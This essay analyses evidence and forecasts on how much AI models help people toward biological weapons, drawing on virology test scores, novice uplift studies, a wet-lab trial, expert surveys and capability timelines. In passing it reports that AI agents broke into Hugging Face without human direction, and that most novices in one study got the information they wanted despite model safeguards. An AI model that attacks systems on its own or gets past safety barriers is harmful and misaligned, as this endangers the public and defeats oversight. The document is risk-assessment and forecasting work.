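The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

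Strict scoring makes the difference between the model and the experts look larger than it is. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Suppose a question has five statements and errors are independent. An expert who scores 22.1% then judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and a model that scores 43.8% does so 85% of the time. The model is still better, but an 11-point improvement per statement is enough to double the score.

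The table shows how the best score has risen. The first three rows come from TakeOverBench's compilation *Biological weapons development*. The last comes from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
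| Best of the latest models | 2026 | 61% |

The odds of a correct answer rose about 1.7-fold in the year to November 2025, and by about as much again at some point in 2026, so the pace has at least held. If the odds kept growing 1.7-fold a year, the best score would rise from 61% to about 73% after one year and 82% after two. This projection rests on only four data points, and the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Specialists average 22% in their own fields, so some of them would probably dispute the official answers.

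Scores from late 2026 are harder to place on this line. SecureBio reports that a pre-release model beat every other model it had tested. The November *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam among the best models, but Beam answered only the 107 questions without images. The report gives the total number of questions as 279, not 322. A forecaster who mixed scores from the two versions could mistake a change in the test for a change in ability.

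Refusals are another problem, and they affect biology more than most subjects. A model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses half of them scores 30% if refusals count as wrong. Stronger safeguards can therefore make a rising trend look flat. On two related tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Testers can correct for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers, but the ones it refuses are probably the most sensitive, and its accuracy on those may be higher or lower than on the rest.

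Most other tests of this kind are no longer useful for projection. Epoch AI found that models had quickly saturated most public question tests on biological risk, with the Virology Capabilities Test an exception. That test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

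### Plans and computer-based work

In a planning test, participants write out how they would complete a hazardous project, and specialists grade the plan without anyone carrying it out. The first such tests found little benefit from AI. In early 2024, OpenAI studied 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND study from the same year found no clear difference between plans made with and without AI, though its participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found limited evidence in the early controlled studies that models added much to what people could already find on the internet.

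Later trials found larger effects. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged that even the best plans were not fully viable. An average score can rise substantially while every plan still contains a fatal mistake.

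A forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from these trials, because the improvement ratio depends on how hard the task is and how well people do without help. From a starting score of 0.37, for example, even perfect plans would be only a 2.7-fold improvement. The Mythos Preview trial found a 1.7-fold improvement and an earlier Anthropic trial with Claude Opus 4.5 found a 1.97-fold one, but that doesn't mean the newer model helped less.

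Models also do well when they work alone on a computer. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared them with human experts on three tasks, each standing in for a step towards an attack. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the organisation's own biologists judged that the model gave experts meaningful help, although it still needed human input.

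Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how much AI models help novices with work of this sort. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between problems with and without AI models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did one long computer-based task, either with or without the models. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

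Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison favours the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while o3 alone scored 43.8%. Novices got less from the models than they could have because they asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers. Uplift could therefore grow as users gain experience, even if models stopped improving.

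### The one large laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that draw on skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group they were in.

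The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | – |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | – |
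| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The interval in the first row runs from 0.24, a large reduction in success, to 2.62, more than a doubling. If 6.6% is the true success rate for people with only the internet, between 1.6% and 17% would succeed with models. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't let most novices complete this kind of work, but its results are consistent both with models that don't help and with models that double the number who succeed.

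So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had also expected a clear benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a simple calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

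The team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. This produced the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI help is better than none, and a ratio above 2.62 is unlikely. The estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. However, it uses far more of the evidence.

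Multiplying the ratio for one task across a whole project would overstate the benefit. Three tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32. The benefit differed between tasks, and many people who finish all three would probably have managed without help.

Other results also suggested modest help. Participants with models finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect and shows signs of a small one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

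The result also becomes less informative as models improve. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August. By September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's general capabilities index was 17 points above GPT-5's, more than a year's progress at the recent rate. Nobody knows how many more novices would complete the laboratory tasks with a model that scores 17 points higher. The trial may overstate the help that the public could get, because the models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers.

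Companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, a member of the trial team writes for METR (2026). He suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so it could afford many trials of this size. But by December 2026, no newer randomised laboratory trial appears to have come out.

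### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The closest thing to an update is a new analysis of the old trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND had found in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on one core task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any hands-on work, a choice that an LLM should be good at making.

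Up to 41% of the people in the AI group who had a workable plan succeeded. The original analysis made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

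Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given the wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that the older models handled badly worded questions less well than the newer ones. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. The real number would probably be lower, since the people who found a workable plan despite poor advice were likely more capable than the rest.

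This makes a larger effect in the next trial more likely, but not certain. Better advice on one task may do little to help people complete the whole sequence, because an unrelated step can still stop them. The analysis does change what forecasters should expect from better models. If wrong advice was a large part of what limited people, uplift should rise as models become more accurate, whereas better models would have made little difference if practical skill had been the only limit.

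### The dispute over tacit skill

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for the part of their work that they can't easily write down, such as the feel for a technique and the ability to tell that something is going wrong. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning biology to learning plumbing or surgery, where people improve by failing repeatedly while someone experienced watches. If acquiring this knowledge is the hard part of making a weapon, a model that supplies excellent instructions removes only a small obstacle.

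The biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence is a Soviet production plant that took five years to produce a weapon designed at another institute, despite receiving detailed instructions and samples. The designers had to work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to local conditions took three of the five years. She argues that AI-generated instructions have the same weakness, and that a novice also can't tell when they are wrong. She adds that turning a pathogen into a weapon takes many more stages, each with its own specialists, which a programme has to coordinate while avoiding detection.

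In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a reply for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps easy skills together with difficult ones. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks alone, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object to relying on laboratory inexperience as a defence, given that American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

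In the Active Site trial, more than half the participants with only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the team had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. This supports the view that novices can pick up single skills quickly. Only 6.6% of the same group finished all three core tasks, which fits the view that combining skills is much harder. The trial has little bearing on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about later stages, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately.

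Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial offers weak support for this, since experts gained more than students but neither gain was statistically significant. In the laboratory trial, prior experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the team recruited only people with little experience.

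If experts do gain first, a trial with novices gives a late warning, because by the time models can bring beginners through a difficult project, they may already have helped trained people do something worse. Anthropic's planning trial shows that models help experts plan on paper, but no published trial has randomly assigned experts to work in a laboratory with or without a model. METR's author thinks such a trial would be much harder to run than his own. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

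Tests of judgement offer indirect evidence on the question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment, and graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with intervals of about seven or eight points either way. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better when given a one-sentence hint, so they often had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

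This supports the view that expert judgement is still a weakness of models, but the benchmark has only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and another good biologist might have chosen differently from the laboratory. The hints also suggest that the weakness could shrink quickly, because a model that already has the knowledge may need only better training in when to use it. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a related test of 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Repeating tests like these over several generations of models would show whether judgement is improving as fast as knowledge has.

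### Specialised biological models

All the models in these trials are general-purpose. Researchers also build biological design tools, which they train on genetic sequences or molecular structures instead of ordinary text. A genome language model, for example, predicts the next part of a genetic sequence much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to help design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses that infect bacteria.

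In principle, a researcher could fit the same kind of scaling law to these models, using loss on held-out sequences instead of loss on text. Predicting design ability from that loss would be harder, because a model can become better at predicting natural sequences without becoming better at designing one that works, and only an experiment can show whether a design works. The available natural sequences also reflect the accidents of evolution and scientists' choices of which organisms to study, so more data of the same kind may add little for a particular purpose.

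Hindustan Times says that the capability of general AI grows predictably with compute and data, but that in biology a fairly small model trained on good data can already do difficult design work. This is a journalist's generalisation from a few results, not a fitted law. If it is even roughly right, training compute is a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. A forecast based on the largest training runs would miss an advance that came from a new dataset and a modest amount of compute.

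General models matter here because they can operate the specialised ones. A design tool usually needs a user who can prepare its inputs, run the software and judge the output. An agent that does this lets more people use the tool, even if the tool doesn't improve. Progress in biology could then follow the trend in coding and tool use, where models have advanced quickly. Hong and colleagues likewise say that their trial's results may not hold for models connected to specialised tools or automated laboratories.

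Automation could also replace some of the manual skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for making a harmless test protein and robots carried them out. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40% from the previous best result. People did little beyond preparing and loading the materials. The problem suited automation because the robots could try thousands of small variations and measure each one, but most laboratory work is less uniform.

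Users of an automated laboratory no longer need manual skill, but they do need access to expensive equipment, usually through a company that can check what its customers order. How much automation raises the security risk depends on those checks as well as on the AI models.

### The thresholds that developers have declared

In 2025, developers began to treat their models as having reached lower-level biology thresholds, mostly as a precaution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May. Zhang, Knight and colleagues say that the company's in-house trials contributed to the decision by finding notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year. According to Hindustan Times,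 all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached". Companies could once cite question tests on which models did worse than experts, but they lost that reassurance when the models overtook the experts. Forecasting when a model will be declared High in biology therefore partly means predicting when its developer will no longer have evidence that it is safe, which can happen well before the model could guide a novice through the work.

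Claude Opus 4 illustrates the gap. Anthropic had already placed it under the stricter safeguards when Active Site began its trial in June 2025. Participants used it along with other models, and the trial found no significant effect on the main measure. This result is compatible with Anthropic's judgment, because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and the company had said only that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help.

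The evidence bears less directly on OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2, which both include help with novel weapons. The laboratory trial tested beginners on established techniques, so even a much larger effect there would not show that a model had reached either level. A planning test with experts is more relevant, but it doesn't test whether anyone can make the plan work.

Whether uplift leads to an attack also depends on how many people would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that the people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. If almost nobody tries, a model that doubles the success rate also doubles the expected number of successful attacks, but that number stays small. Even one success could kill a great many people. No benchmark or trial measures how many people would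 try, so a projection of harm needs a separate estimate of that number.

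## Asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can extend a trend only if someone has measured the same thing several times. There is no series of AI-assisted epidemics, and the one large laboratory trial gives a single data point. For questions like these, researchers ask experts and forecasters to estimate probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and judge forecasts, has run several of the most relevant surveys. It usually asks both specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts.

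### How a structured survey works

A survey question needs a specific outcome and a date, so that everyone answers the same question and someone can later check the answers. For example, the Institute asks for the probability that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. "Will AI make epidemics more likely?" would be too vague. In its later survey, the Institute counted epidemics caused by accidental laboratory leaks as well as those caused by attacks.

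The answers to such questions vary widely. Suppose five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The mean is 2.3%, mostly because of the person who said 10%. Surveys of rare events therefore usually report the median, but the median alone doesn't show that the highest answer is a thousand times the lowest. A careful survey also reports the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

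A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else has happened first. Each person's answers should fit together:

P(epidemic) = P(condition) × P(epidemic if the condition holds) + P(no condition) × P(epidemic if it doesn't).

Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 0.3%, thinks the condition has a 10% chance of being met, and would put the risk at 1.5% if it were. To be consistent, they must put the risk at about 0.17% if it isn't met. If the condition is then met and nothing else changes, their overall forecast should rise to 1.5%.

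A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) calls this a known flaw, because readers usually want to know what the condition would cause. If models match top virologists on a test, AI has probably advanced in many other ways too, and those advances could account for some of the extra risk.

Researchers can also ask the same people the same questions again after new evidence arrives. Changes in the answers indicate how much weight respondents give the evidence and whether they are moving closer to agreement.

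### A virology test that models passed years early

The Institute's first study on this subject, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

Participants then forecast the risk of an epidemic in 2028 for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that a test in early 2026 had shown that models had it. The median expert forecast rose to 1.5% if models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of questions about failed experiments on which o3 beat most specialists. Several other capabilities had similar effects. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% if the annual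 risk stayed at 0.3%, and 14% if it stayed at 1.5%.

Most survey participants did not expect models to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it already matched the best one. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates that performance to April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. Models could probably also already give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, which was another capability on the list.

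The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. This is a reduction of nearly nine tenths in the increase above 0.3%. The lower forecast also assumed that frontier models stayed closed, so it is less reassuring about open-weight models.

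These small probabilities are not very consistent. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza is a far greater achievement than matching virologists on a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate was lower for it, at 1.25% against 1.5%. The two figures come from separate questions and the sample was small, so the difference means little, but it does suggest that respondents had no precise way of estimating risk from a capability.

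GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model that combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events, and its figures are of the same order as the survey's. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produces significant results in a study of operational risk. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. Because the model relies partly on expert judgement, as the survey does, the agreement between them is only partly independent.

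o3 met the condition behind the 1.5% forecast when it matched the virologists. The Institute's next survey began after August 2025, when that result was already public, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, the comparison raises the possibility that people expect larger effects from a capability when it is hypothetical than once it exists.

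### A laboratory trial that few people finished

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Active Site's trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

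| Group | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 novices in that group would have finished. Only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The error for the internet-only group is less certain. If the true rate had been 12%, we would expect about nine of the 76 people to finish, but there would still be about a 9% chance of five or fewer finishing, so the actual result of five could be due to chance.

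The trial is much less informative about the proportional benefit. The overall medians imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists were the least accurate on both success rates, but their medians imply a gain of only a third, almost the same as the trial's later pooled estimate of 1.32. Their main mistake may therefore have been to overestimate novices, with or without models, as Active Site itself had done.

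The evidence is too weak to conclude that superforecasters understand laboratories better than virologists do. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups at the 5% level. When they redrew the sample at random many times, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. This makes the order likely, but we can't tell from one trial with 17 virologists whether it would recur.

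### How the risk estimates moved

In the first round, the median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, none of whom was a virologist, gave a median of 0.18%.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the results and surveyed 65 of them again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus from start to finish fell considerably more. Respondents thus treated the trial as strong evidence about laboratory skill but weaker evidence about epidemics, which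 also depend on whether anyone tries to cause one and what happens after the laboratory work.

Their conditional forecasts followed the same pattern. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3% if only 5% of the novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did, so a tenfold increase in laboratory success raised the forecast risk only about fourfold.

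After learning the results, respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only exactly five successes would fall in that range. A repeat could easily produce three or eight by chance, so the respondents' close agreement shouldn't inspire much confidence.

These forecasts may also be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice caused many of the failures in one core task, and newer models give bad advice less often.

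### How well the pattern holds up

In these two studies, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on a test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Other surveys support the first finding. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

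Later evidence is consistent with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AISI made the same kind of mistake about Zero Energy. But these errors all come from a few years of unusually fast progress, when almost any cautious forecast of AI scores would have been too low. If progress slowed, the same forecasting habits could produce forecasts that are accurate or even too high.

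The second half of the pattern depends on a single trial. Asking 77 people about it doesn't provide 77 independent tests, because one unexpected difficulty in the laboratory can make all of them wrong. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, researchers also don't yet know whether trials overstate or understate the effects of AI on real-world biology.

Both errors could come from assuming that test scores and laboratory help go closely together. On a test, a model works alone and a program or grader marks its answer, whereas in the laboratory a person has to ask the right question, recognise good advice and carry it out. Someone who makes this assumption will be surprised when a model does well on the test, and may then expect too much from it in the laboratory. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it.

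For now, it seems reasonable to expect AI models to reach given test scores somewhat earlier than experts forecast. We don't have a similar basis for reducing forecasts of how much AI helps with laboratory work by a fixed amount, because the size of the error in 2025 may reflect the particular models, tasks and participants.

### How fast capability will rise

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panellists' forecasts included METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks.

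The best horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. By the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters expected 3.5, and members of the public expected 3. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast less than three weeks after it was made, and came close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

The same experts didn't expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. These medians are hard to reconcile with the short-term forecasts, in which the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. The 2030 median implies that either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or many of them didn't check one answer against the other. Ord's argument about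 the rising cost of reinforcement learning would be one reason to expect a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), describes AI systems rapidly speeding up AI research, which in turn produces more capable systems. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's three hours to the eight-hour milestone in about six months, reaching it in late 2026.

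Part of this disagreement is about how much weight to give the recent trend, and better measurements of new models could largely settle that part. The disagreement about AI doing AI research is harder to settle. The help from AI that Anthropic's engineers reported was, on average, still too weak by Cunningham and colleagues' criterion for progress to keep accelerating on its own. The AI Futures Project's case depends on that help growing quickly as models learn to do more of the research.

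Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, doubts that the current approach will lead to reliable general intelligence. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that these models learn statistical patterns and fail unpredictably when a problem differs from their training data. He thinks reliable AI will need to combine neural networks with methods that use explicit symbols and rules.

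Problems without a known solution are the best test of the claim that models can only repeat familiar attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy counts against that claim. Marcus can fairly cite the model's failure on Irregular's hardest challenges and its weak judgement about laboratory experiments, but a model can cross a security threshold without being reliable at everything.

Official cyber assessments start from how attackers behave and how well organisations defend themselves. In May 2025, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and it expected skilled people to remain involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing the attack. This at least came close to refuting the assessment, months before 2027. Whether it did depends on what counts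 as an "advanced" attack. Haigh's response to Zero Energy shows that by December the agency took the possibility of such attacks much more seriously.

### What more capability would do

People who agree on how capable models will be can still disagree about how much harm they will cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) separates the two questions by asking LEAP panellists to assume either slow or rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

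For cybercrime, the panel forecast the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to almost $21 billion in 2025.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Average growth per year from 2025 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |

Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and the median expert expected slower growth than that even with rapid AI progress. The scenarios differ much less in forecast losses than in AI capability. One reason may be that many panellists expected fraud, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the losses. Breaking into a hardened network, the skill that Zero Energy tests, may matter little for fraud. Still, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion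 or more.

The speed of progress made more difference to the experts' forecasts of the worst outcomes. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. Panellists across the range agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one that large could happen.

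The main dispute about AI's effects in biology is whether more capable models would lead to more attempted attacks. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. In her account, attackers rarely choose biological weapons because they can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and because bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those alternatives easier too, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive. She accepts that automated laboratories or new kinds of attackers could change this.

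This argument applies best to people with a specific goal. It is weaker for someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, and it doesn't cover accidents. Novice trials may also miss the groups that matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and similarly equipped groups may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small gain could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialists and advanced facilities. For example, doubling a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% adds one percentage point, while raising an expert group's chance from 50% to 55% adds five.

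AI systems have begun to forecast these risks too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four frontier models. In September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, again meaning the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, was 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's experts had given 2%. The models also forecast that the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would reach 176 by March 2027, nine points above GPT-6 Astra's score. The recent trend implied a gain of about seven points. A model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by about 40% when it was conditioned on a higher index score than the model had forecast.

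The higher figure from the dashboard is a weak reason to revise the experts' estimate. An AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting benchmark in July, which is a reason to take these forecasts seriously, but that benchmark can only score questions that already have answers. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems the Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

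### Disagreements that rest on definitions

LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, while *AI 2027* placed it in 2027. Part of that gap comes from how each forecast defines AGI. In LEAP's question, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model that could automate AI research but did only mediocre legal work wouldn't qualify. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

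The definition of AGI can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project expects automated research to lead quickly to systems that would meet it. The definition also matters little for security. According to the newspaper Expansión, Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but that dispute doesn't affect whether the model could break into a company network.

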